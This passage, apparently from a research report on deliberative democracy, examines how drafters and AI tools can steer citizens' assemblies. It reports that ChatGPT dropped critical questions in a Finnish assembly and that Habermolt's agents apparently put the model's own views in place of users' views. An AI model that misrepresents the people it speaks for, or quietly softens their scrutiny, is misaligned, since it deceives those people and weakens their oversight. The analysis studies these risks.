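| Varied? | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Relevant? | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Useful? | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Understandable? | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Members rated their own questions as less useful than the AI's first set, but the topic changed each time, so the ratings are hard to compare. The comments are more informative. After the third meeting, members complained that the AI's questions were too general, too similar and too nice. The organisers noticed that ChatGPT had dropped critical questions even from the first set, including one about whether Finland had to be part of the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left. It also dropped questions that began with "why". After the second meeting, when members had written their own questions, the experts told the organisers that they had been put in a difficult position.

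The facilitators' opinions changed more than the members'. Their average rating of AI's usefulness fell from 8.2 to 3.6 after the third meeting and recovered to 6.1 by the end, while the members' fell from 6.9 to 5.8 and then rose to 6.7. Facilitators found ChatGPT helpful for grouping recommendations and removing duplicates, but warned that it could lose interesting details. Editing the facts it had condensed took longer than the organisers had allowed. Both groups ended undecided about whether assemblies should use more AI or less.

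Those softened questions may have affected the final statement. One of the assembly's four themes was energy advice, much of which comes from Motiva, a state-owned company. Motiva sat on the steering group that set the assembly's task, wrote the briefing on energy advice, and supplied two of the three experts on that panel. In that session, ChatGPT reduced each small group's questions to two. The members could not edit them, and nearly every group ended up with the same ones. Facilitators thought the hearing gave a rather one-sided picture as a result. The final statement recommends that Motiva continue its work on energy advice and receive enough money for it.

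There is no evidence that anyone intended this, and the members may have been right about Motiva. Still, the case shows how steering can get past even a strong ratification procedure. The members could edit every word and vote on every recommendation, but they could not easily tell what tougher questions would have revealed.

As with the peacebuilders, nobody compared the final statement with one produced another way. The same research group has since designed an experiment that could help with this. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a randomised study of about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. The study varied whether the students used AI to learn about the issue and whether they used it to combine their views. The students then rated the result.

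### When the endorser is also a model

On Habermolt, a public website launched by AI researchers, AI agents vote for users, who need not be present. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) explain in *HABERMOLT* that each user's agent interviews her and keeps notes on her views. The agent then joins discussions on its own schedule, where it writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each earlier agent's ranking, where it stays until that agent moves it. Until then, the statement has a position in the vote that neither the user nor her agent chose.

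Users can edit or withdraw anything their agents have written, and a weekly email shows each user the recent action that looks most likely to misrepresent her. So ratification has become a right to object afterwards, with silence counted as approval. Of the 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. It seems more likely that many of the others never looked than that they were all satisfied.

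When agents wrote opinions from their notes alone, their opinions were more alike than when they first interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own views were replacing the users'. If so, a vote among these agents partly counts one model's views many times.

The few users who complained usually wanted a claim softened or a missing point added. Sometimes the rewriting did not help. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point about history but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

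There is a reasonable case for letting agents ratify statements. People already let elected representatives vote for them, and an agent can read hundreds of opinions before evaluating a draft, which few people would do. Habermolt's agents can see every opinion in a discussion and can propose a new statement if an important view seems to be missing. This could help catch omissions, the fault human voters are least able to spot, but it might not, especially if the agents tend to miss the same things.

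Agents may also become good at predicting what their users want. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on Brazilians' choices between policies from the two main programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed people always side with their own political camp. But even an accurate prediction is not consent, because a person who reads a draft can change her mind or notice a problem that her earlier answers gave no hint of.

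Habermolt is the only one of these three cases in which anyone compared the winning text with independently drafted ones. For ten discussions, Low and colleagues produced statements by several other methods, including having a single model read all the opinions and write one. Two AI judges then decided, for each agent, which statement better represented its user. Habermolt's winning statements beat the single model's in 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other.

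The judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, so they could not detect anything the agents had got wrong about their users, which limits the support this result gives the voting procedure. The judges also disagreed widely with each other. When the single model had instructions to be specific, one judge chose its statement over the ordinary version 26% of the time and the other did so 87% of the time. Whether users appear to endorse a text can therefore depend on which model answers for them. Low and colleagues did not ask the users themselves to choose between the statements.

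## How citizens' assemblies vote on their final recommendations

The members of Finland's energy assembly voted on their recommendations one by one. This kind of approval is rarely "line by line", though people sometimes call it that. Somebody has to decide how much text each vote covers, which matters for steering because members can't reject a passage separately unless it has its own vote.

Two French citizens' assemblies voted on different units of their recommendations. The climate convention of 2019 to 2020 voted on bundles of measures. The convention on children's time voted in 2025 on the titles of proposals, and then on individual changes to the text. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory assembly, hosted both.

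### Bundles at the climate convention

The climate convention's 150 members had to find fair ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They worked mostly in five groups of about 30, each on a subject such as housing or transport, and produced well over a hundred measures.

The Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Règlement des votes* (2020), in its version of 30 May, sorted these measures into objectives. Members cast one vote on each objective, and it covered the introduction, all the measures and any recommendations. One example in the rules is the objective of developing alternatives to the private car. It contained a larger and more widely available bonus for sustainable travel, a reform of the mileage allowance and a bicycle loan scheme. A member who wanted the bonus and the bicycles but thought the mileage reform would hurt rural drivers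 had to take all three or none. (She could have tried to delete the reform by amendment, but the deadline for proposing one had passed in March.)

An invented example shows how much a vote on a bundle can hide. Suppose the 150 members fall into three equal camps, each of which badly wants one of the measures and mildly dislikes the other two. The numbers show how much each camp gains or loses from each measure:

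| Members | Travel bonus | Mileage reform | Bicycle loans | Whole objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 50 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| 50 | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

If members vote yes on the objective whenever their total is positive, it passes 150 to 0. If they vote on its measures separately, each one loses 100 to 50. So a group can unanimously approve a bundle even when two-thirds of its members oppose each measure in it.

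Such a bundle can be a reasonable compromise. Everyone in the example prefers it to nothing, and, as in many compromises, each camp gets what it cares about most by accepting two things it mildly dislikes. Separate votes would have prevented this. Measures can also depend on each other, as when a tax on driving seems fair only if people have another way to travel. But a drafter can also get an unpopular measure passed by bundling it with popular ones, and no one can tell from the result of the vote which of these happened. At the climate convention, the measures came from the members' own groups, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely.

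Members voted differently on proposals to change the constitution, taking them one at a time. If two proposals changed the same article for the same purpose, members first chose between them. The reason given in the rules is that individual members had put these proposals forward, whereas the climate measures came out of collective work. As a result, members had the most choice over the texts that had received the least group work. They had much less choice over how to pay for the measures. The facilitators summarized members' ideas on financing, revised the summary after an online discussion, and then asked members whether they adopted it as a whole.

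Members rejected a bundle containing an objective that would have cut the working week to 28 hours. They then voted on the report as a whole, and 95% approved it.

The last figure is the most likely to make headlines, but it is the least informative about the text. A member who strongly opposed one objective could express this in the final vote only by opposing nine months of work, including everything she liked. This is why votes on whole reports tend to be lopsided. Ville de Paris' *Convention citoyenne sur la protection et les temps de l'enfant à l'école* (2026) passed unanimously with one abstention, and the Finnish assembly was unanimous too. These results show that members would rather publish the report than not, but they cannot establish whether members were happy with most of its sentences.

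### Legal versions that stood unless members objected

The climate convention's measures were mostly in everyday language, but the government would need legal texts to act on them. A committee of ten wrote those texts. Its members included a member of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws, a law lecturer, and the head of the environment ministry's carbon markets office.

The Convention citoyenne pour le climat's *Méthodologie suivie par le comité légistique* (2020) describes how the legal drafting committee tried to give each measure as much legal force as possible. The committee sometimes had to be "imaginative" when members had not said who a measure applied to or how it would work. It put some missing rates and dates in square brackets. In some cases it kept the members' aim but changed their wording, which could not fit into existing law. In others it offered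 variants that the government was more likely to carry out. Lawyers have good reasons for each of these steps, but each could also move the text away from what members wanted.

Under the convention's rules, each thematic group was responsible for checking that the legal versions of its measures matched the originals. Before the final session, the group's members could vote online to exclude a version that did not match. If at least 15 of them did, the version stayed out of the report. Otherwise, it appeared next to the measure. The roughly 120 members outside the group had no vote on whether the two matched.

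Like Habermolt's right to object afterwards, this opt-out counts silence as approval. Suppose 12 members of a group of 30 exclude a legal version, 3 look at it and find it acceptable, and 15 never log in. The version would lose an ordinary vote 12 to 3, but it stands under the opt-out.

The rule also requires many people to notice the same problem. If each of the 30 members independently has a 40% chance of spotting a departure and objecting, somebody will almost certainly object, but the chance that at least 15 will is only about 18%. The real figure might be higher, because a member who spots the problem could warn the rest. She would still have to persuade 14 others to object before the text was removed, even though it needed no supporters to be included.

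Members had to compare the legal version with their own measure side by side to see how the two differed. The committee's markup, which struck through words it would remove from existing law and printed new words in purple, showed only how the law would change. Most of the committee's notes explained its reasoning and pointed out legal difficulties, which would have helped anyone who read them. Members also had online votes in the first half of June on amendments, constitutional changes and the financing note, so some silence probably came from people who had not found time to read the legal versions.

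One argument for the opt-out is that the report included the legal versions alongside the members' measures, so ministers and journalists could compare them. Another is that members asked to vote on every legal text might have approved them all without reading any. The rule is defensible if the convener reports that fewer than 15 members of a group objected. It would be misleading to say that the members had approved the lawyers' wording.

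### Voting on titles

The 133 members of the convention on children's time met from June to November 2025 to recommend how to organise children's days, weeks and years to help their learning, development and health. Three overseers, who checked that the process was fair, describe in CESE's *Rapport du Collège des garantes* how the convention's report was written. The facilitators wrote it from the members' discussions, apart from a short manifesto that members wrote themselves. Some members questioned this, but the overseers thought it necessary in the time available, and members discussed and amended the drafts extensively. They did much of this in themed subgroups, so a member who had spent the autumn on screen time might know little about the details of the school calendar.

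On 29 October, ten days before members voted on the proposals, the governance committee that ran the convention decided how the final votes would work. According to its minutes, CESE's *Réunion du Comité de gouvernance de la Convention citoyenne* (2025), members would hear each proposal's title read out and then say whether they were in favour of adopting the proposal, without discussing each one in plenary. The committee insisted that everyone should first be able to study the proposals in detail, so it set aside more than an hour for individual reading. It specified that this was not extra time for deliberation, and wanted the organisers to explain this well in advance to avoid frustration.

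In an hour and a half, members would have had less than four minutes to read each of the 25 proposals. The 20 they adopted take up more than 60 pages of the final report. Members already knew some of the proposals well, which made the reading easier. But the agenda included no time for someone who found a problem while reading to tell the others before the vote.

CESE's *Rapport de la Convention citoyenne sur les temps de l'enfant* (2025) gives the results of the vote on 8 November. These are some of them, with the titles slightly shortened:

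| Title | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start lessons at 9 or later in secondary schools | 95.1% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Do homework mainly at school, with some review at home | 80.2% | 9.1% | 10.7% |
| Do homework only at school | 36.9% | 54.1% | 9.0% |
| Alternate seven weeks of school and two of holiday, with two holiday zones instead of three | 75.6% | 16.8% | 7.6% |
| Reduce the length of holidays | 32.0% | 61.5% | 6.6% |
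| Strengthen the legal framework for parental support, with access guaranteed by the public parenting service | 69.5% | 16.1% | 14.4% |
| Create a public parenting service | 65.6% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Five of the 25 proposals failed, so the vote was clearly more than a formality. Members could also choose between rival versions of an idea. According to the CESE minutes of 5 November, the committee decided to put both versions to a vote if members were still undecided between them after the last discussions. This is probably why there were two proposals on homework. Members rejected the strict version and adopted the milder one, which gave politicians more information than a vote on a single draft would have.

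A proposal's title may not describe everything in it. The proposal to reduce the length of holidays would have shortened the summer break but lengthened the Christmas one. It would also have stopped the use of secondary schools as exam centres, a practice that sends many pupils home early in the summer. A member who voted against it because of its title would not have known that it included a longer Christmas holiday. Similarly, a member who voted for the adopted proposal on parental support because of its title would not have known that it included a compulsory parenting charter for companies. Members who used the reading time well would have known about both, but the results cannot show how many did.

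Two titles also changed between the vote and publication. Members adopted a "staggered and optional" arrival period before lessons, but the printed title leaves out "optional". This could matter a good deal to parents and teachers who see only the list of proposals, even if the full text keeps the period voluntary.

The other change removed the mention of a public parenting service from the title of the proposal on parental support, because the service had fallen one vote short of the 66% it needed. The correction was sensible, but the report lists every change to the text that members voted on individually, and neither of these two changes is on that list.

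Members voted on each proposal separately, but they approved the 28-page first part of the report in a single vote, with 91.9% in favour. That part sets out what is wrong with children's lives at present, which problems matter most and what would have to change. Much of a report's framing is in this kind of text, because readers learn from it what the proposals are for. A member who wanted less about school and more about poverty could object only by voting against the whole part or by getting a specific change onto the agenda.

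Approval was high whether facilitators or members had written the text. The introduction, which the facilitators drafted, got 93.5%, and the members' own manifesto got 89.4%. The summary, which busy readers are most likely to use, got the lowest approval, at 81.4%.

### One change at a time

Before the last session, five outside experts read the report. According to the CESE minutes of 8 October, the committee had told them to look only for factual errors and unsuitable terms. Two weeks later, it excluded proposal titles from the review and noted in the CESE minutes of 22 October that people could interpret "factual errors" in different ways.

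The experts' suggestions did stretch the term. Five of them went to a vote on 22 November:

| Reviewers' change | For |
|---|---|
| Replace "hundreds of billions of euros" for school buildings with "considerable sums" | 84.6% |
| Require building standards to be "demanding" instead of above current norms | 93.0% |
| Reword the summary of what a new ministry for children would cover | 80.5% |
| Rewrite the ministry's powers and budgets and remove its "interministerial dimension" | 58.0% |
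| Remove the power of prefects, the state's local representatives, to make areas work together | 73.8% |

The first change looks like a correction to a doubtful figure, and the last may have corrected a mistake about what prefects can do. A factual error is harder to see in the request for standards above current norms. Asking for "demanding" standards is weaker, and a future government could more easily claim to have met that request. Members accepted this change by 106 votes to 3, so they may simply have agreed with it. Because it had its own vote, they could at least see that someone wanted to soften the text, and could refuse.

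Members refused one change, the rewrite of the ministry's powers, which got 65 votes, with 41 against and 6 abstentions. Under the plan of 29 October, members would have held up a green card to accept a change or a red card to refuse it, and a simple majority would have decided. On the day, members could also abstain, and a change needed 66%. With the same votes for and against, the original plan would have put the experts' version into the report. Members appear to have used electronic handsets instead of cards, since the overseers say the formal votes in the last two sessions used handsets.

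Members voted in the same way on four changes from their own subgroups and passed all of them. One replaced a paragraph of figures with a statement that children's services badly lacked staff and money. Another added a note that members had spent no dedicated time on the written submissions from unions, local authorities and other organisations. Assemblies do not usually record limitations of their own process, but 93.8% voted for this note.

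Members notice changes much more easily when they vote on each one separately. At the climate convention, members had to find for themselves where the lawyers had departed from their wording. Here the organisers pointed out each change, and members only had to decide whether they liked it. The protection depends on a complete list. The governance committee had arranged to examine the experts' comments before passing them on. Members decided on the changes they saw, but they could not vote on a comment that the committee held back or an edit that nobody listed.

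### Ballot papers and live editing

Irish assemblies have voted on paper ballots that let members choose between options. In April 2017, an assembly considered the article of the constitution that banned almost all abortions. In the first ballot, 87% of members voted against keeping the article in full. In the second, 56% voted to replace or amend it rather than delete it. Members then voted on what the new provision should do and when abortion should be legal.

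In a sequence like this, members who lose one vote can still influence the next. Someone who wanted to delete the article could still help decide what would replace it, whereas a yes-or-no vote on a finished text would have given her no such role. But members can choose only from the options on the ballot paper, and when a vote is close, the way those options are worded or divided may decide it. At the 2023 assembly on drugs use, legalising cannabis lost to a health-led approach by one vote.

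A Swiss assembly in November 2025 gave its members closer control of the wording. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days to make proposals about AI, and they did not use AI to do so. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they drafted proposals in five groups and debated them together on the last day. They voted when they had to choose between proposals, and the organisers edited the wording on a large screen while everyone watched. The centre says it then published the approved French text unchanged.

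Editing in front of the whole room largely solves the problem of unlisted edits, because members see each change as it happens and can object at once. It is practical for 40 people and 20 short proposals, but a 250-page report would take weeks. The method may also favour people who think fast and don't mind interrupting.

Even here, members approved only part of what the centre published. The centre says they formally approved the issues, objectives and proposals. The preamble summarises remarks they made at the end of the assembly. It attributes to participants a call for limits on the ability of AI systems to make decisions autonomously, which is not among the proposals they approved. Some of them surely said it, and perhaps most agreed, but anyone who quotes the preamble as the assembly's position is quoting text that members did not vote on. Members rated their satisfaction with the final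 report at 10.4 out of 11, but they did so at the end of the four days, about three months before the centre published it.

### What members can reject

Each way of dividing the text gives members a different power of refusal:

| Members vote on | They can reject | They cannot reject separately |
|---|---|---|
| A whole report | Everything at once | Any part of it |
| A bundle | An objective with all its measures | One of the measures |
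| A title | A proposal | A detail in the text beneath it |
| A single change | That change | Text that nobody has proposed to change |
| Options on a ballot paper | The options they don't choose | The selection of options |

Suppose the council's statement on the voting age has five paragraphs, and one sentence misstates what the residents want. In a vote on the whole statement, residents must either accept the error or reject the other four paragraphs with it. Voting on each paragraph lets them reject only the one that contains the error. If a resident can put the sentence itself to a vote, they can remove it and keep the rest.

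Voting on smaller units of text helps much less with omissions, because members cannot restore a missing point by rejecting paragraphs. Someone has to add it, and assemblies often stop allowing additions before the final vote. In the last two sessions of the convention on children's time, when members could finally read all the proposals together, the committee allowed them to refine existing proposals but not introduce new ones.

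## The drafter's advantage and the right to amend

When members can vote on a text but cannot change it, they may approve one that most of them would have written differently. How far a drafter can take advantage of this depends largely on what happens if they reject the text. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled this relationship for local referendums on public spending. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and residents vote yes or no. If the budget fails, spending reverts to an amount set by law, which may be last year's figure or zero. The official wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what every voter wants.

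Romer and Rosenthal call this official the agenda setter. Whoever writes the final text for a citizens' assembly is in a similar position if members can only accept or reject it.

### How far a text can stray and still pass

In a simple model, every possible text lies on a line from 0 to 100, where 0 changes nothing and 100 is the most drastic change anyone wants. Each member has an ideal point, *x*, the text she would choose herself, and she prefers whichever of two texts is closer to it.

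If the fallback is 0, rejecting the text leaves her at a distance of *x* from what she wants. A text at *y* is better for her if it is closer than that:

|*y* − *x*| < *x*, which means that *y* lies between 0 and 2*x*.

A member whose ideal point is 30 will vote for any text below 60. She will accept 59, although it is nearly twice as drastic as she would like, because she cannot vote for 30.

Suppose an assembly has 101 members, with ideal points at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. A simple majority decides, and the drafter wants the most drastic text possible. The median member, at 50, is equally far from a text at 100 and the status quo at 0. If members who are indifferent vote yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, a text at 100 passes by 51 votes to 50, even though 75 of the 101 members would have preferred a text at 50 to the one that passed.

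If members can freely propose changes, they will end up at 50. One member proposes replacing 100 with 75, and the 88 members who are closer to 75 vote for it. Another proposes 50, which beats 75 by 63 to 38. After that, every amendment fails. A proposal to move to 40, for example, would win only 45 votes.

Without amendments, a better fallback still limits the drafter. If rejection would leave the group at 30 instead of 0, the median member is 20 away from the fallback, so she refuses anything above 70.

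| Fallback | Most drastic text that passes | Its distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 45 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

A worse fallback gives the drafter more room because members compare the text with the fallback and not with what they would have written. (A higher endorsement threshold would give this drafter less room, since she would need the votes of members further from her own position.)

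Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the point with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If voters reject the plan, they keep the old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement they will approve, and if it is bad enough, they will approve one that every voter considers too expensive. Voters can even be better off when an official may spend a modest sum without their approval, because he can no longer threaten to leave them with nothing.

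This is a problem for citizens' assemblies, because the members who most want change are the worst off if a proposal fails. *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020) recounts that President Macron promised the French climate convention that its most fully developed proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum or to parliament, among other routes. The promise gave members a good reason to take the work seriously. It also meant they would give up more by voting an objective down, so a member who wanted climate action had a reason to accept more that she disliked.

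The law fixes the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model, but in a participatory process the convener usually chooses it or leaves it vague. The drafter in the gas pipeline example left it vague when he said he did not know what he would do if too few people agreed. The city council could weaken its drafter's position by promising to publish all forty residents' opinions, unedited, if the statement fails. A resident who disliked the statement could then reject it without silencing the group.

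### Several issues at once

Amendments lead to the median only if people's positions can be placed along a single line. A statement on the voting age may also cover school lessons, registration and which elections to include, and people who agree on one of these may disagree on the others. When they do, there is usually no version that would win a vote against every other version.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey considered voters who simply choose whichever of two options they prefer in each vote. He showed that when several issues are at stake, an agenda setter who picks the right sequence of votes can lead these voters to any outcome she likes. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he proved under more general conditions that a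 chain of majority votes can connect almost any two outcomes.

An example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, shows how such a chain works. Three members rank four texts:

| Member | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The group starts with Z, and the setter wants W. She first proposes Y, which beats Z by two votes to one. Then she proposes X, which beats Y, and finally W, which beats X, both by two to one. A majority approved every step, but all three members like the final text less than the one they started with.

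These members might have avoided this by thinking ahead. Earlier theorists found that far-sighted voters limit a setter who must announce her sequence of proposals in advance. Under that rule, the setter in this example could get X but not W. Ali and colleagues show that she regains her power if she can write each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Suppose she has three proposals, and the members foresee this and consider rejecting Y at the outset. She would still have two proposals left, enough to take them from Z to Y and then to X. A majority prefers W to X, so it accepts Y and lets her reach W.

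Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite outcome wherever the group starts, as long as she can always find a change that both she and a majority would like. In the standard model, this condition almost always holds when three or more separate issues are at stake. The setter also needs a deadline, because she would have much less power if members could keep reopening the text indefinitely. This gives her an incentive to invent reasons to stop. Citizens' assemblies and online sessions already end on a fixed date, usually for innocent reasons.

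It would be hard to plan such a sequence for a real group. The setter would have to know everyone's preferences in detail, and it is usually easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it. But Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe a chance they had to try. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the aircraft for its fleet. Preliminary discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote.

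Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the club's fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. They arranged the choice as a series of votes, and the club chose the fleet they wanted. They then studied the effect in laboratory committees. They concluded that, in some circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not yet know how wide that range was.

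Members who are being steered may not feel that anything is wrong. Plott and Merlob found in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* that the designer of a process could steer a group's decisions through its subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules, and that participants still thought the process was fair. So if participants in an assembly or an AI-mediated session say in a survey that they were treated fairly, that is good news about their experience but weak evidence that nobody steered them.

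One benefit of an agenda setter is that somebody decides when to stop. When several issues are open to amendment, a group can otherwise cycle through proposals without settling on one. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, usually quickly.

### What amendment costs and what it buys

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) compares two ways of handling a proposal in a legislature dividing a fixed sum of money. Under a closed rule, one randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes on it at once. Under an open rule, a second randomly chosen member can either send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment. If she offers one, the group chooses between the two versions, and another member gets the same opportunity in the next round. Each extra round reduces the value of the money.

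Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested both rules on groups of five people, mostly students, who had $25 to divide and lost 20% of it with every round of delay. In theory, a proposer under the closed rule should be able to keep $17. She needs two votes besides her own. If the group rejects her proposal, $20 will remain, and each member can expect a fifth of it, or $4, on average. So she can offer $4 each to two members and nothing to the other two.

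Actual proposers took much less than that, but the right to amend still made a clear difference:

| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average share when the group accepted | $8.30 | $6.21 |
| Combined offer to the two worst-off members, last five of 15 divisions | $3.29 | $7.06 |
| Groups that accepted in the first round | 96% | 75% |

Under the open rule, a proposer who offers somebody nothing risks having that person chosen to respond. The right to amend therefore protected people even when nobody used it, because proposers wrote fairer proposals to avoid an amendment. The open rule also caused delay, though less than Baron and Ferejohn's theory predicted.

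Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, argue that the original theory made open rules look better than they are. Baron and Ferejohn had assumed that anyone who would amend a proposal would also vote against it. But a member may want to amend a proposal and, if she doesn't get the chance, still vote for it to avoid another round. A proposer can therefore ignore more people's wishes. After correcting for this, Britz and Gersbach find longer delays and less equal divisions. Sometimes the delays do so much harm that every member could expect to do better under a closed rule.

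They also find that open rules work better in small groups. They suggest that a large legislature could delegate the bargaining to a representative committee that can amend freely, then hold a yes-or-no vote in the full body. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders followed roughly this pattern in 2024, when a small panel could ask for changes and everyone else could only vote. The arrangement depends on how closely the panel resembles the rest of the group.

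Unlike a division of money, a statement can often include one person's point without removing another's. But participants still compete over the opening paragraph, the summary and the few recommendations that a minister will read.

### Amending the climate convention's text

The French climate convention (Convention citoyenne pour le climat) gave its members a real but limited right to amend. Under its voting rules, any member could propose a written change with a short explanation, and did not have to use legal language. She had until midnight on 16 March 2020 to submit it, and until midnight the next day, when France's first Covid lockdown began, to have at least 20 members, including herself, support it by name. The pandemic delayed the final session until June, but the updated rules kept the March deadline.

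Twenty members were about 13% of the convention. The equivalent in the council's group of forty residents would be six. The nine residents who wanted better politics lessons first could easily meet that requirement, but only if they knew about each other.

Amendments could make an objective more or less ambitious, and could change the details of a measure or delete it. They could not delete a whole objective, but this mattered little because members could vote the objective down later. The ban on adding measures mattered more. In terms of the model, members could move a text along the line and take an unpopular measure out of a popular bundle, but they could not add a good idea that a working group had overlooked. They could therefore correct exaggerations much more easily than omissions. There is a reasonable case for such a ban, since experts and other members would have had little time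 to examine a new measure.

The organisers set up an amendments office of two facilitators, two members of the expert group that advised the convention, one member of the legal drafting committee, and two citizens who had sat on the governance committee. The office helped convention members write their amendments and checked that these followed the rules. It could suggest merging similar or contradictory amendments, if their authors agreed. It also judged whether to accept unusual or unexpectedly complex amendments, with the coherence and readability of the final report in mind.

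Such a check can stop a report from contradicting itself. But almost any serious objection makes a text less coherent, at least until someone rewrites the rest to match, so the criterion left the office a lot of discretion. Five of the office's seven members came from the teams that ran or advised the convention. An office with a majority of ordinary members, or a right to appeal to the full assembly, would have been a better safeguard.

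Members discussed the amendments online on 30 May. Under the rules, an amendment's supporters had 90 seconds to present it, and its opponents had the same time to reply. If two amendments conflicted, members first chose between them. They then voted from 1 to 8 June on whether to adopt the winner or keep the original wording. A simple majority of votes cast was enough.

### Criticising without amending

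A critique-and-revise round resembles a closed rule, since members cannot change the text themselves. But their critiques also give the drafter more information, which can work against them.

Suppose the fallback is 0, and the drafter wants the most drastic text that will pass. She thinks the median member is equally likely to be at 40 or 50. A text at 80 would pass either way. A text at 100 would have only an even chance, and she would get nothing if it failed, so she puts her first draft at 80. Most members write in their critiques that the draft goes too far, but she also learns from the critiques that the median is at 50. She now knows that 100 will pass, so her next version is even more drastic.

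An honest drafter would use the same comments to move from 80 to 50. Critiques therefore help members only if the drafter aims to represent their views. The revised statements in the Habermas Machine experiments gave the minority more weight than the first drafts had, which is some evidence that the machine used its information well.

Like free amendment, the machine's pairwise method of choosing a draft can also favor the median member. If members' views fall along a single line and the machine predicts everyone's preferences correctly, it would select the candidate closest to the median member's position. But if none of the machine's candidates is near the median, nobody else can supply one.

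Members choosing between an old version and a revised one also follow much the same procedure as the voters in Ali and colleagues' model, in that the drafter sees their reactions before writing the next option. There is no evidence that any AI mediator has planned several versions ahead to exploit this, and the Habermas Machine experiments had only one round of revision. A convener who wanted many rounds on a text with many issues would have more reason to worry.

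Letting members put their own text on the final ballot would be a simple protection. In the earlier example, a rival text at 50 would beat a draft at any other position, so the drafter would have to come close to the median herself, even if the members' text was clumsy and nobody expected it to win. Habermolt already lets users' agents propose rival statements. In a group of forty, the convener could let any six residents submit one.

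### Limits of the model

Romer and Rosenthal's official has a clear aim, but a facilitator or an AI mediator may have no position on the voting age and draft only to win approval. Such a drafter can still steer. With 101 members and a fallback of 0, a text at 100 gets 51 votes and a text at 50 gets 76. A text at 2 gets 100 votes, because almost everyone considers it slightly better than the fallback. If the convener judges the drafter by the size of the yes vote, the safest choice is a text that proposes almost no change. This may partly explain why statements selected for broad agreement tend to be bland.

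The model also assumes that members know where a text lies on the line. But a member may read a text at 100 as if it were at 70, especially if its most drastic consequence is in a subordinate clause. A right to amend does not help her if she sees nothing to change. She may also misjudge the fallback. If she doesn't realize that the council would respond to a "no" by commissioning a better draft, she may accept more than she needs to. Conveners should therefore say before the vote exactly what they will do if the text fails.

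Amendments favour people who are confident and organised. Suppose the text is at 100, and the only amendment put to a vote comes from a few well-connected members who want almost no change. They propose replacing 100 with 1. The 51 members from 0 to 50 are closer to 1, so the amendment passes by 51 votes to 50. The text has moved from one extreme to the other, and the median member is barely better off. The outcome reaches 50 only if other members have the time and knowledge to propose something in between.

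Finding 20 named supporters is easiest for a member who knows plenty of people and doesn't mind asking them. The climate convention's amendments office offered a telephone hotline and help with writing, which would have helped members who were uncomfortable writing out an argument. But those members still had to find allies and put their names to a public disagreement. An anonymous list of members' objections, with the number of people who shared each one, would have made this easier.

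Minorities may also do worse when the majority can amend freely. If everyone in the majority wants the same text, the median member is one of them, and votes on amendments will move the text all the way to the majority's position. The Habermas Machine's drafts typically stopped well short of that. A minority might therefore prefer a drafter who tries to balance everyone's opinions, even though it couldn't force the drafter to do so.

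## What an endorsement threshold does and does not guarantee

An endorsement threshold is the share of approval a text needs before a group calls it its own. Many groups require more than a narrow majority, which could outvote everyone else. People usually quote the threshold as a single number, such as 66% or 80%, but its meaning also depends on the denominator, the total number of votes that the yes votes are divided by.

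### Who counts as a voter

Suppose 150 members vote on a recommendation, with 120 in favour, 20 against and 10 abstaining. The voting rules of the Convention citoyenne pour le climat count only yes and no votes, so the recommendation would get 120 out of 140, or 85.7%. According to the CESE minutes of 29 October 2025, the convention on children's time also counted abstentions, so there it would get 120 out of 150, or 80%.

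The climate convention required more than 50%, so the recommendation would pass there with either result. The 2025 convention adopted a proposal without reservation if support reached 85%. If support was between 66% and 85%, it adopted the proposal but set aside space in the report for members' disagreements. The recommendation would therefore be adopted without reservation at 85.7% but not at 80%.

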